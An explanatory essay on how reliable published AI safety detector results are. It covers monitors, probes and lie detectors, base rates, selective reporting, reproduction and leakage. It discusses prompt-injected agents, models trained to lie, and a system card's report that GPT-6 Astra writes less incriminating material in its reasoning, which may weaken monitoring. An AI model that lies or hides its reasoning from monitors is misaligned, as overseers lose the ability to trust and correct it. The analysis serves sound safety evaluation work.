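# How far safety decisions can rely on published detector results

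## What a detector score measures and what a safety decision needs

In AI safety, a detector is any method that scores an input, an output or an internal state of an AI system and flags it as belonging to an unwanted class. That class might be requests for help with a cyberattack, lies, or the actions of an agent (a model that works through a task by calling tools such as email or a terminal) after an attacker has secretly given it new instructions. Companies run some detectors on live systems, where they are called monitors. Researchers run many more on test sets and publish the scores, and developers and regulators choose safeguards partly on the basis of those scores. But a score describes how a detector did on one test, with one mix of cases, and a safety decision usually depends on something else.

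### Kinds of detector

The quickest detector to set up is a prompted judge, a language model that reads a transcript and answers whether the unwanted behaviour is there, without being trained for the task. In *Did you lie?*, a comparison of lie detectors by the UK government's AI Security Institute, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) had GPT-5.5 Pro grade from 0 to 10 how confident it was that another model was lying, and counted 8 or more as a lie. Each check requires a full call to a language model. Using a judge about as capable as the monitored model to check every interaction could double the cost of the service, according to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026), an account of Google DeepMind's misuse detectors.

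A trained classifier learns from labelled examples instead. It can be as small as a logistic regression (a weighted sum of features) over the tools an agent called, which runs on an ordinary processor. It can also be a guard model such as Llama Guard 4, a language model tuned to read a policy and answer "safe" or "unsafe" in one call. Much of the expense is in collecting and labelling the examples, and a classifier tends to miss what its categories don't cover. The guard models tested in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) had no category for prompt injection, where a malicious instruction reaches an agent inside an email or web page.

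A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's activations, the internal numbers the model computes while processing text. Because the model computes those numbers anyway, running the probe adds little cost, which Kramár and colleagues put at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost of a language-model classifier. They also tested a combined system that used the probe for clear cases and sent doubtful ones to Gemini 2.5 Flash. It made fewer errors on their weighted test than Flash alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost, though the error bars were wide. However, only someone with access to a model's internals can run a probe.

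Reasoning models write out their working before they answer, and a monitor of written reasoning reads both the working and the answer. It is usually a prompted judge with more to read. OpenAI built one from GPT-4o and a simple prompt to watch a model of the o1 and o3-mini class during training. In *The Agent Knew* (2026), one call to such a monitor took 33 seconds, longer than the agents' own turns (6 to 30 seconds). Reading a score off the agent's activations took under 20 microseconds, plus up to a tenth of a second where the method needed an extra pass through the model. The monitor's delay matters little for an audit the next morning, but a great deal if the check has to finish before the agent sends money. If the monitor rereads the whole transcript at every step, the total text it processes grows roughly with the square of the transcript's length.

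### Thresholds and error rates

Most detectors produce a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which a case is flagged. That threshold determines two rates. Recall, or the true positive rate, is the share of true cases that the detector flags, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. Some papers, including *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026), report the miss rate, which is one minus recall. Lowering the threshold can raise both recall and the false positive rate but never reduce them. A recall figure is therefore uninformative without the false positive rate, since a detector that flags everything has perfect recall.

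Setting the threshold requires judging how much each kind of error matters, and the technical papers make that judgement openly. Kramár and colleagues weighted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, because attacks are rare, and twenty-five times as heavily as a false alarm on a harmless question about security. *ScopeJudge* (2026), on monitors for AI agents that do authorised hacking, recommends two settings rather than one best score. A miss there lets an agent act outside its permitted scope, while a false alarm interrupts a human, who may start approving things without looking after enough interruptions.

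Two common metrics summarize a detector's performance in a single number. AUROC is the chance that a random true case scores higher than a random harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It doesn't depend on a threshold. Balanced accuracy is the average, at a chosen threshold, of recall and the share of harmless cases correctly passed, and 0.5 is again guessing. A detector can do much better on one metric than on the other. One probe that Cooney and colleagues tested on models trained to lie had a median AUROC of 0.75 but a median balanced accuracy of 0.52. The probe still tended to score lies higher than honest answers, but the threshold, which the researchers had set on ordinary chat responses, no longer separated the two. Someone choosing this probe for its AUROC would have got a detector that performed close to chance at that threshold.

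### The base rate

Neither AUROC nor balanced accuracy changes with the base rate, which is how common true cases are among everything the detector sees. Precision does. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are true cases, and with base rate $\pi$, recall $r$ and false positive rate $f$ it is

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f}$$

Take a detector with a recall of 96% and a false positive rate of 1%, which most readers would call excellent, and suppose one transcript in 1,000 is a true case. Out of 100,000 transcripts, 100 are true cases and the detector flags 96 of them. It also flags 1% of the other 99,900, which is 999. So 1,095 flags contain 96 true cases, a precision of about 8.8%. The same detector looks very different at other base rates:

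| Base rate | True cases flagged, per 100,000 | False flags, per 100,000 | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 48,000 | 500 | 99.0% |
| 10% | 9,600 | 900 | 91.4% |
| 1% | 960 | 990 | 49.2% |
| 0.1% | 96 | 999 | 8.8% |
| 0.01% | about 10 | 1,000 | 1.0% |

Published tests mostly sit near the top of this table, and live systems sit near the bottom. Attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test cases in eleven evaluations of agent detectors audited in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026). The paper also works through the conversion for a simple detector with an AUROC of 0.879. If 2% of sessions are attacks, the detector raises 203 alerts per 1,000 sessions and about 15 of them are real, a precision of 0.076. Precision also depends on the kind of harmless session. It was 0.117 against plainly benign sessions and 0.039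 against harmless ones built to resemble attacks.

Better recall barely improves precision. In the worked example, even perfect recall would raise precision only from 8.8% to 9.1%. Lowering the false positive rate helps much more. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) gives a similar calculation, in which recall is 90% and one case in 1,000 is an attack. Cutting the false positive rate from 1% to 0.1% then raises precision from 8.3% to 47.4%. Whether a precision of 8% is enough depends on what a flag triggers. If it triggers a phone call before a large bank transfer, eleven needless calls per fraud stopped may be acceptable. If it blocks routine calls, 8% is probably too low.

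Precision depends heavily on the base rate, so Pramod and colleagues omit it and F1, which combines precision and recall. They instead report recall at a fixed false positive budget. The budget comes from how many flags reviewers can read, and the team can set the threshold from harmless traffic alone, without knowing how common attacks are. Some detectors have no threshold that meets the budget. If a judge gives its top score to a quarter of harmless transcripts, as one of their designs did, any threshold low enough to flag anything will flag at least that quarter.

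What a published rate means can depend on the unit being scored and on when a flag counts. A monitor that judges every step of a 30-step transcript with a 1% false positive rate per step will flag about 26% of harmless transcripts, if its errors are independent. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) had models check reasoning step by step for mistakes, and the weakest checker flagged about 82% of the clean traces at least once, while the strongest flagged about 3%. Recall normally counts a flag anywhere in the transcript, even after a file has been stolen. When Pramod and colleagues counted only flags between the agent's first harmful step and the completion of the attacker's goal, every monitor they tried did poorly on attacks that a user had split into innocent-looking requests.

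### Reported, reproduced and deployed performance

Even after the metric is chosen, "the detector's recall" can mean three different numbers. Reported performance is the result a publication gives for its own test. Reproduced performance is the result someone else gets by rerunning that test. Deployed performance is what the detector achieves where people use it, and it is the number that matters for a safety decision.

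One lie-detecting probe shows how much a published detector score can differ from what a safety decision needs. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues published the probe in 2025 with a recall of at least 96% at a 1% false positive rate. When Cooney and colleagues rebuilt it, they found that the released code set the threshold differently from the method in the paper. After they corrected this, recall was 73.2%. They then trained the same kind of probe on newer models, where its median balanced accuracy was 0.85 for models prompted to lie and 0.52 for models trained to lie. Even the 0.52 does not measure performance in deployment. That is the figure a safety decision most needs, but it has to be extrapolated because nobody has a collection of capable models that lie strategically of their own accord.

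A detector's reported and deployed performance can differ for several unrelated reasons. Researchers may have run many variants and published the best one. The code or the statistics may contain a mistake. Researchers may have tuned the new detector carefully but not the old one, which inflates the new detector's advantage even if its own score is correct. The labels may be wrong, which can lower a score as well as raise it. Conditions may also have changed, such as new tools, longer transcripts, a different model, or an attacker who adapts. Re-running the test is a good way to find mistakes in code. It helps much less with wrong labels or changed conditions, because the second run uses the same labels and conditions as the first, so a score that reproduces exactly can still be a poor guide to deployed performance.

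### What different decisions need

How much this matters depends on the decision. Some decisions need only a ranking, some need a rough size, and some need a guaranteed minimum.

A team choosing between two monitors needs to know which is better on its own traffic and within its budget. If both published scores are too high by a similar amount, the team's choice stays the same. But a different base rate may change it. In *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026), a study of detectors for AI-generated images, the main results favored an ensemble over a single detector in practice. But when only 1% of images were synthetic, the single detector had a precision of 0.57 and the ensemble 0.13, because the ensemble's false positive rate was about nine times higher.

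Deciding how many reviewers to hire requires only a rough estimate of the detector's error rates, mainly the false positive rate, since nearly all flags are false when true cases are rare. An estimate that is off by a third would be inconvenient, but a tenfold error would make the staffing plan unworkable. The trade publication SecurityBrief reported that OpenAI had monitored tens of millions of internal coding sessions over five months and that about 1,000 raised moderate-severity alerts, many of them from the company's own deliberate tests. A monitor with a 1% false positive rate would have produced at least 100,000 false flags on that traffic.

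How far a release decision can rely on a detector score depends on what other evidence supports the release. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its *Safety overview* (2026) described the model's alignment as the "primary lever" against misbehaviour and monitoring as an additional layer. Part of the evidence for alignment came from a detector, which raised roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour for Astra as for its predecessor on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. This comparison is valid only if the detector catches the same share of misbehaviour in both models, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also reports that Astra is less likely to put incriminating information in its written reasoning. If the detector relied on that reasoning, some of the drop could be because it missed more of Astra's misbehaviour. The card gives other evidence for better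 alignment, so the release did not rely on this count alone.

That is supporting use, where the detector's result is considered alongside other evidence and the decision would not be wrong merely because the result was. In load-bearing use, the decision would be wrong if the stated performance were wrong. Cooney and colleagues draw much the same line for lie detectors. Their "weak hope" is that a detector serves as one auditing tool among several, useful even if it picks up general misbehaviour rather than lying as such. Their "strong hope" is that it supports confident claims about what a model believes, for example that there is at least a 95% probability that the model does not believe it has some particular goal. They call such claims load-bearing in safety arguments. Using a detector result to state a risk level is often load-bearing, as is using one in a safety case (a structured, evidence-based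 argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use) that has no other evidence on the point.

Load-bearing claims need a guaranteed minimum because they usually rest on the absence of a flag, and the strength of that evidence depends almost entirely on recall. Suppose a team thinks there is a 10% chance that a model hides a goal. It asks the model once, and a detector with a 1% false positive rate raises no flag. If recall is 96%, the chance falls to about 0.4%. If recall is 73.2%, it falls to 2.9%, more than six times as high. If recall is 5% (a balanced accuracy of 0.52 at that false positive rate), it falls only to 9.6%, so the team has learned almost nothing. In the earlier example of 100,000 transcripts, a drop in recall from 96% to 73.2% would lower precision only from 8.8% to 6.8%, and the reviewers reading the flags might never notice.

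Cooney and colleagues conclude that the strong hope is well out of reach for current methods but that the weak hope remains plausible. GLM 5.1 was one of the more capable models they tested. On that model, after heavy tuning, the best single-layer detector that did not read the model's reasoning reached a balanced accuracy of 0.91 on prompted lies. They judged that insufficient for confident claims about beliefs.

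## Selective reporting and the incentives behind it

Someone decides what to report after testing a detector. If that decision depends on how good the result looks, published scores will tend to be too high, even when each one is correct.

Publication bias occurs when a study's result affects whether it is published. Suppose five teams train probes to catch a model that deliberately does badly on tests. Four get an AUROC near 0.6 and move on to other work, and the fifth gets 0.85 and writes a paper. Readers can't tell from that paper that the other four probes existed. Outcome reporting bias occurs when a published study leaves out measurements because of their results. For example, a team might measure its monitor's AUROC, delay and recall at a 1% false positive rate, then omit the recall because it was poor. A careful reader can notice the missing metric. Selection of the best variant occurs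 when a team tests several versions of one detector and reports only the best score. For example, a team might train a probe on each of a model's 40 layers, score all 40 on the test set, and report the best layer's score as the probe's performance. The score would be fair if the team had picked the layer on separate data and then run the test once.

The argument that incentives inflate published scores has three premises: journals and conferences prefer positive and novel results, researchers have many choices of data, metric, layer, prompt and threshold, and readers see only the results selected for publication. If all three hold, the average published score exceeds the true one. The evidence for these premises is uneven, and most of the good measurements come from outside AI safety.

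### The preference for positive results

Psychology offers the clearest test of the first premise, through a format called the Registered Report. A journal reviews the study plan before the researchers collect any data. If it accepts the plan and the researchers follow it, it publishes the paper whatever the results. The journal *Cortex* launched the format in 2013 and over 300 journals have adopted it, according to *Practical routes to preregistration*. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 Registered Reports with 152 ordinary psychology papers. The results supported the paper's first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the Registered Reports.

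Some of that gap may have other causes. Researchers choose the format themselves, and those who doubt a hypothesis may prefer a format that guarantees publication even if the hypothesis fails. But a 96% success rate is suspicious even without that comparison. Scheel points out in *Positive result rates in psychology* that psychology studies are notorious for low statistical power, which means they often miss real effects. Such studies shouldn't succeed 96% of the time even if every hypothesis were true. Medicine has a more direct measurement, a count of which finished trials were published. *Implementing open science and reproducible research practices in mental health research* cites a finding that 98% of positive antidepressant trials were published, compared with only 48% of negative ones.

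*LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (Lee, 2026) recounts a finding by Franco and colleagues that researchers never wrote up about two-thirds of the null results from experiments funded by the US National Science Foundation. Authors seem to anticipate what venues want and do much of the selecting themselves, before editors see the results.

Evidence about machine learning is thinner. *Reproducibility* (2025), a paper on AI governance, argues from how science works in general that negative results seldom appear in AI because reviewers reject them, writing them up takes time, few people cite them and funders prefer success. Some researchers have counted winning claims. McGreivy and Hakim, for example, found 76 in 82 papers on one use of machine learning. But a high success rate is weaker evidence of selective reporting here than in psychology, because a psychologist tests a fixed hypothesis,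 while an engineer keeps changing a method until it works and then publishes it. Even honest engineers would therefore report mostly successes. The problem is that they usually decide a method works when its test score is high.

### Free choices and missing measurements

Someone building a probe might try 30 layers, four prompts, three ways of averaging over the text and five training sets, which makes 1,800 combinations before choosing a metric or threshold. *The worst of both worlds*, by Hullman, Kapoor and colleagues, compares how researchers go wrong in psychology and in machine learning. They argue that psychologists drift towards analyses that reach statistical significance, while machine learning researchers drift towards comparisons that beat the best earlier score, for instance by filtering the data after seeing results. This can happen in either field without dishonesty.

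There is good evidence that researchers steer towards targets. White, Parsons and colleagues (2023), in *Evidence of questionable research practices in clinical prediction models*, searched more than 19 million medical abstracts and extracted 306,888 values of the AUC, which is another name for AUROC. Medical authors often give values above 0.7, 0.8 or 0.9 labels such as "acceptable" and "excellent", although the cut-offs have no scientific basis. A histogram of the values should be smooth if the labels have no influence, but this one had too many values just above each cut-off and too few just below. Researchers can get a value over a cut-off by, for example, dropping cases that are hard to fit, choosing the random split of the data that gives the best score, or rounding 0.79 up to 0.8. Someone testing a detector could do any of these.

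White and colleagues found a similar pattern in *PLOS ONE*, which welcomes negative results and does not select for novelty, so journals' preferences can't be the whole explanation. Raising a model's score from 0.79 to 0.81 would be enough to produce the pile-up, so the histogram is strong evidence that researchers adjust their results but weak evidence that they inflate them by much.

The third premise, that readers see only the results that survive selection, is easiest to check by looking for missing measurements. *Not Every Input Needs Everything* (Mai, Tran Quy and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 2,289 papers on systems that decide which model, or which part of a model, should handle an input, such as a probe that passes doubtful cases to a larger model. Some of these methods blend several components instead of picking one. Among papers on blending that reported quality, 86% claimed to beat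 their own baseline. But 47% of the papers on blending left out computing cost and 73% left out delay, both of which blending might be expected to make worse. Of those that did report cost, 43% claimed a saving. If none of the papers that left out cost achieved a saving, the share among all papers on blending falls to 22%. The same assumption for delay lowers the share claiming an improvement from 30% to 9%. The true shares are probably somewhere in between, since some authors don't care about speed.

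Mai and colleagues also found that only 25% of the empirical papers reported how much results varied across training runs with different random starting points. For the rest, readers have little basis for telling a real gain from chance.

If the premises hold, inflation should be worst in small studies, where chance has the most room. Saidi, Dasarathy and Berisha (2024), in *Unraveling overoptimism and publication bias in ML-driven science*, tested this on classifiers that diagnose brain disorders. More training data should raise accuracy or leave it level. In the published studies of Alzheimer's disease and schizophrenia from brain scans, reported accuracy falls as the number of patients rises. They model the accuracy that a team measures with $n$ patients as

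$$y_n = A + \alpha n^{\beta} + w_n, \qquad w_n \sim \mathcal{N}\!\left(\frac{\zeta}{\sqrt{n}},\ \frac{c^2}{n}\right)$$

Here $A$ is the accuracy that unlimited data would give, and $\alpha n^{\beta}$ (with both constants negative) is the shortfall from having only $n$ patients. The term $w_n$ combines chance with overfitting, which is learning the quirks of the test data; $\zeta$ sets the size of the overfitting and $c$ the size of the chance variation. A team publishes only if $y_n$ clears some threshold. Working backwards from the published values gives an estimate of $A$, which can then be compared with later, larger studies:

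| Diagnosis from brain scans | Estimated limit (95% interval) | Later large study |
|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's disease | 0.88 (0.84–0.96) | 0.91 |
| Schizophrenia | 0.73 (0.70–0.81) | 0.80 |
| Autism | 0.87 (0.80–0.93) | 0.75 |

The autism estimate was still far too high after the correction. The method also fits one curve to a whole field, and small studies may score well for reasons other than selective reporting, such as recruiting similar patients. So the downward slope supports the argument, but the corrected figures shouldn't be treated as measurements.

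### The winner's curse

Reporting only the best of several variants inflates measured performance, even when every test is run correctly. Suppose 20 detectors all have a true recall of exactly 80%, and a researcher tests each on 200 true cases, with independent errors. Each measured recall has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.8 \times 0.2 / 200}$, or about 2.8 percentage points. The 20 scores will average close to 80%, but the highest of 20 draws from a normal distribution is, on average, about 1.87 standard errors above the mean, so the expected best score is about 85%. Because of this effect, known as the winner's curse, a team that adopts the top-scoring detector would expect about 15 misses per 100 true cases when the true average is 20.

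Møllersen and Holsbø (2023), in *Accounting for multiplicity in machine learning benchmark performance*, give the exact version. Let $P_z$ be the probability that one detector makes at most $z$ errors on the test. With $m$ independent and equally good detectors,

$$P(\text{the best makes at most } z \text{ errors}) = 1 - (1 - P_z)^m$$

In the example, a single detector has about a 4% chance of catching at least 170 of the 200 cases. With 20 detectors, the chance that at least one does so is nearly 60%. In their own illustration, 1,000 classifiers each guess 20 coin flips, and there is an 18% chance that at least one gets at least 90% right.

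The inflation depends on the number of attempts and on the size of the test. This table gives the expected best recall when every detector's true recall is 80%:

| Detectors tried | 50 true cases | 200 true cases | 2,000 true cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 86% | 83% | 81% |
| 20 | 90% | 85% | 82% |
| 100 | 93% | 87% | 82% |
| 1,000 | 96% | 89% | 83% |

Using a small test inflates the best score about as much as trying a very large number of detectors. Cutting the test from 200 cases to 50 adds five points to the best score among 20 detectors, while going from 20 detectors to 1,000 adds four. This is a problem for safety work, where real examples of the behaviour are often scarce.

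These figures assume independent errors, which is too pessimistic when researchers run all the detectors on the same test set. Probes often miss the same lies, so their scores rise and fall together. An easy test set raises every score without widening the differences between them, and picking the top score gains only from those differences. If all 20 detectors made identical errors, choosing the best would be the same as choosing at random.

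Møllersen and Holsbø simulated 1,000 classifiers with a true accuracy of 90% on a test of 3,000 cases. The expected best score was 91.7% with independent errors and 91.4% when the errors of any two classifiers had a correlation of 0.36, as in real image classifiers. With that correlation, the best of the 20 detectors above would score about 84%. With a correlation of 0.9, which might be more realistic for probes on neighbouring layers, it would score just under 82%. The bias shrinks further when the detectors differ in true quality, because the weak ones rarely score highest. But correlation doesn't remove the luck of the test set as a whole, and in the simulation it roughly doubled the standard deviation of the best score, from 0.18 to 0.35 points.

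An inflated record also makes better methods look worse. In the independent version of the simulation, a newcomer with a true accuracy of 91.05% is better than all 1,000 existing classifiers, yet it has only about a 10% chance of reaching the expected top score. Møllersen and Holsbø found a similar problem when they reanalysed a real contest with 3,498 teams and 13,840 test cases. They estimate that the winning score of 91.2% overstated the best true accuracy by only half a percentage point. But about a third of the teams had scored above the corrected figure, so the results gave very little evidence about which of them was best.

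### Private variants on a public leaderboard

The best-documented case of variant selection in AI concerns chatbots. On the leaderboard Chatbot Arena, visitors compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one, and the site converts the votes into a score for each model. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, analysed two million of these contests. They found that some companies tested several versions of a model privately and published only the score of the version they chose. They identified 27 private variants that Meta tested from January to March 2025, shortly before it released Llama 4, and 10 that Google tested in the same period. They found none from academic labs.

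The gain from testing many variants and reporting only the best score is disputed. Singh and colleagues simulated it but report the result inconsistently, giving a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. Arena, as the leaderboard is now called, replied that the simulation used an arbitrary spread of scores, and put the real effect at around 11 points after 50 variants and 3,000 votes. Both sides have a stake in the dispute, since Arena is defending its own rankings and many of the critics work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

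Singh and colleagues ran a live experiment that is more informative than the simulation. They submitted the same model twice under different names, and it scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models in between. Arena correctly objected that the error bars overlap, so the difference is only noise, but a company exploits that noise when it submits many variants and keeps the best. Taking the higher of the two scores gains 8.5 points over their average, which is the same order of magnitude as Arena's own estimate and far below 100. Larger gains require variants that really differ, and part of the gain then comes from a better model.

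Arena also replies, more convincingly, that voting continues after a model's release, and because earlier luck doesn't affect new votes, the bias fades. Arena's policy since April, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), still lets companies test several variants and withdraw them, but it treats a score earned before release as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. Detector papers rarely have a similar safeguard, so a selected score that was inflated by luck stays that way unless someone reruns the detector on new cases.

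### Research done by AI

AI agents that build and test detectors could make selection worse by making attempts easier, which moves a project towards the bottom row of the table above. They may also favour positive results. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, asked 26 language models to propose hypotheses for research puzzles from recent preprints. The human researchers had predicted no effect in only 0.8% of papers, and every model did so less often. In 90.6% of the cases where the humans had predicted no effect, none of the models did.

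The models were lenient judges too. They placed nearly every hypothesis in the upper middle of the scale, and rated AI-written hypotheses as more novel than the scientists' own (by 6.67 to 4.36 in the case of Gemini 2.5 Flash). This could matter for conferences. Submissions to ICLR, one of the largest in machine learning, rose from roughly 7,000 in 2024 to nearly 20,000 in 2026, and 21% of its 2026 reviews were apparently written entirely by AI, according to figures that Lee cites from the company Pangram Labs. (The 21% is itself the output of a detector.)

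None of this settles whether an agent would leave a failed probe out of its report. Bao and colleagues studied what models propose and how they judge, and mostly excluded computing papers. Lee argues that models trained on a literature full of successes reproduce its optimistic bias, but the experiments Lee proposes have yet to be run. Agents might even reduce selective reporting if someone asks to see their logs, which can record every attempt with almost no effort.

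### Whether corrections arrive in time

Machine learning also rewards researchers who find flaws in existing work. NeurIPS, another of the largest conferences, accepted *The Leaderboard Illusion* in 2025, and a critical reappraisal of reinforcement learning by Agarwal and colleagues won an award. Safety researchers seem especially willing to publish negative results. Cooney and colleagues published the lower recall they found for a well-known lie-detecting probe, and Anthropic has published its own failure with lie detectors. These examples expose a real weakness in the first premise, because the failure of a famous method is itself a novel result. The four abandoned probes still remain unpublished, because nobody has heard of the method and its failure is not novel.

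Corrections are also slow and easy to miss. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that machine learning conferences need a separate track for refutations, and collect cases where the current system worked badly. The reinforcement learning reappraisal covered prominent papers up to six years old. A published critique of one well-known paper has 2% as many citations as the paper itself. One researcher found that a new training method had beaten a badly tuned rival, but reported this only on Twitter because the field would not value a paper about it. The largest conferences generally have no way to attach a correction to a paper, and cannot force its authors to withdraw it.

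Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that these are anecdotes, and some come from their own disputes. They also describe a case in which critics of a defence against adversarial attacks later found errors in their own experiments and had to revise their claims. Critics gain from reporting dramatic failures, so refutations deserve some of the same suspicion as inventors' claims of success.

For a safety decision, the main problem with self-correction is the delay. The lie-detecting probe appeared in 2025 and the corrected recall in 2026, so anyone who relied on the probe in between had only the higher figure. Others had reason to check this detector because it was prominent, and most detectors get less attention. Self-correction therefore helps someone choosing among established methods, but is of little use to someone who must decide next month about a new one. Caveats in the original paper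 avoid this delay because they are available the day it appears.

### Company reports

A company can publish a report on its own detectors without persuading any reviewer, so the incentive to get published mostly doesn't apply. Commercial incentives do, and they can favor different results. Academics who build a detector and companies that sell one both want it to catch a lot. But a company that runs a detector on its own new model looks better if the detector catches little, even if only because the detector is weak, so the bias to look for in that case is a test that was too easy to pass.

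Companies also have more freedom over what to leave out, as when Anthropic withheld some examples from the public version of a risk report. This can be justified, because a list of what a monitor misses could help attackers evade it. But an outsider can't easily tell whether an omission protects users or the company. Companies do sometimes report unflattering findings. OpenAI, for example, disclosed the change in GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning that may weaken its monitoring evidence.

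Reporting only the best of many results inflates a detector's apparent performance by the same amount whatever the motive, so a regulator needs to know how many detectors, thresholds and test sets a company tried before it chose the ones it reported. A company that keeps proper records can provide those numbers, but nobody can provide them for a whole research field, because many failed attempts were never written up.

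## Whether reported results can be reproduced

Even without selective reporting, a published score can be wrong because the code has a bug or does something other than what the paper describes. The usual check is for someone else to try to reproduce the result, but people mean different things by "reproduce".

### Re-running, rebuilding and testing on new data

The easiest check is to run the authors' own code on their own data. If this doesn't reproduce the reported score, the cause is often mundane, such as a missing file, a newer version of a software library or a different random seed. Such a failure mostly shows that the authors released too little for anyone to check their result, though occasionally it turns out that the final code never produced the published number. A matching score confirms that the authors reported their program's output correctly, but it doesn't rule out mistakes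 in the program.

A second team can instead write its own code from the paper's description. This exposes more bugs, because two teams working separately are unlikely to make the same mistake. But if the second team can't reproduce theSCORE, the original score may be wrong, the second team may have made a mistake, or the paper may leave out a detail that the result depends on. A missing detail is also a problem, because anyone who builds the detector from the paper will probably get that detail wrong.

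Researchers can also test whether the conclusion holds on new data. If it doesn't, that doesn't mean the original work was wrong. A probe trained on lies about geography might miss lies about money, but its reported score on geography would still be accurate.

*What Do Machine Learning Researchers Mean by "Reproducible"?* (Raff, Benaroch and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 101 papers and found that they used the word for eight different concerns. It defines reproducibility as another team getting the same result with the original code and data, and replicability as getting it with different code or data. About 17% of the papers focused on reproducibility in this sense and 16% on replicability. Only 4% focused on whether existing code gives similar results on different data, which is what someone about to run a detector on their own traffic most needs to know.

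### How often rebuilding works

*A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research* (Raff, 2019) is the best-known record of attempts to rebuild published methods. Raff tried to implement 255 papers, published from 1984 to 2017, without looking at the authors' code, and succeeded with 162 (63.5%).

A paper counted as a success if Raff's code confirmed at least 75% of its claims. As a last resort, Raff accepted numbers within 10% of the published ones. These rules are sensible for checking whether an algorithm basically works, but they are too loose for many safety decisions. If a paper reports a recall of 96%, a rebuilt detector with a recall of 87% could pass, although it misses 13 true cases in 100 instead of 4.

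The 63.5% figure can't be generalized to machine learning as a whole, let alone to detectors, because Raff chose papers out of personal interest and included none published after 2017. The factors associated with success are more informative. Readability, which Raff measured by how many readings a paper took to implement, had the strongest association. Reproduction was also more likely to succeed when a paper specified its hyperparameters (settings that researchers choose before training) and when its authors replied to questions. The year of publication made no significant difference, so either there is no reproducibility crisis or, as Raff points out, it has been going on for decades.

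Raff also found no significant link between whether a paper's results could be reproduced and whether its authors had released code. Raff deliberately avoided reading any released code, so the finding suggests only that authors who release code don't write noticeably clearer papers.

### Attempts by AI agents

Rebuilding a paper is slow work, and researchers have started giving it to AI agents. Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *RECLAIM*, tested four agents on 100 papers from the 2025 NeurIPS conference. For each paper they fixed one result in advance, normally the cheapest experiment that would still support the central claim, with a tolerance and a budget of computing time. They grouped the papers by what the original authors had released:

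| What the authors released | Papers | Success rate of the best agent |
|---|---|---|
| Code, data and trained model | 34 | 41% |
| Code and data, but no trained model | 33 | 27% |
| Data, but no code | 33 | 15% |

The agents succeeded in 73 of 400 attempts (18%), compared with Raff's 63.5%, but most of the failures reflect the agents' limits more than the quality of published research. Salunkhe and colleagues had checked by hand that the papers in the top row came with everything needed, and every agent still failed on most of them. Failed attempts used only 29% of their computing budget on average, so most stopped well before the limit. In 63 attempts, the agent wrote the whole method without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers. The four agents also weren't the strongest available.

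One failed reproduction should lower confidence in a result only slightly, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose 90% of the results in the top row are sound, and the best agent never "reproduces" an unsound one. The agent succeeds on 41% of the papers and fails on 59%, and sound results make up 49 of those 59 percentage points. A result that the agent fails to reproduce therefore still has about an 83% chance of being sound. The 90% is a guess, but a failure can't be strong evidence against a particular paper when the agent fails on most sound ones.

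Published results are hard to reproduce partly because papers leave things out. Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026) write in *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* that a paper "lossily compresses" the research behind it, so anyone rebuilding the work has to guess the rest. Their agents had 60 minutes and a seventh of one graphics processor to recreate a figure, and ran a smaller version of the experiment if the full one wouldn't fit. If the smaller version shows no effect, the effect may still appear at full scale. Falck and colleagues also trained an agent specifically for replication, and it outperformed both Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on 73% of the machine learning tasks. All three worked from the same papers, so a low score can't be blamed on the papers alone.

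Successes also need checking, because an agent can copy the target number from the paper. Salunkhe and colleagues had a separate model trace each reported number back to the run that produced it, and gave copying a score of zero. They also mention a 2026 challenge at ICML, another large conference, whose organisers re-verified every claim that an agent had refuted a paper. For now, it seems right to treat an audited success as fairly good evidence that a result can be reproduced, and a failure as a reason for a person to investigate.

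### Leakage

Some errors remain however many times the code is re-run. One is leakage, in which a detector receives information in testing that would not be available in use. Leakage inflates the score by the same amount each time the same code is run.

The standard account is by Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*. They distinguish eight types, and each has an easily imagined counterpart in detector research:

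| Type of leakage | How it could happen with a detector |
|---|---|
| No separate test set | A team scores its probe on the transcripts it trained on |
| Preparing training and test data together | A team rescales activations using averages that include the test transcripts |
| Choosing features on both together | A team picks the tools an agent classifier looks at using all the labels, including those of the test set |
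| Duplicates | The same attack prompt appears in training and in testing |
| Illegitimate features | A judge sees the instruction that told the model to lie |
| Temporal leakage | A team trains on June's attacks and tests on May's |
| Dependent samples | Steps from a single agent run end up in both training and test data |
| Biased choice of test cases | A team drops the transcripts its labellers found hard |

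Careful design prevents much of this. When Cooney and colleagues tested their prompted judge, they removed the system prompt (the model's standing instructions) so that the judge couldn't read the order to lie. They also tuned their detectors on questions and lie-inducing prompts that were not in the final test.

Kapoor and Narayanan's main case study is about predicting civil wars. They examined 12 papers that came with code and data. Four of these claimed that complex machine learning models clearly beat logistic regression, a much older statistical method, and all four had leakage. A typical error was to fill in missing values using the training and test data together, so the filled-in values in the test data carried traces of the answers. Once Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, the complex models did no better than logistic regression in three of the papers. In the fourth, their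 lead in AUROC shrank from 0.14 to 0.015.

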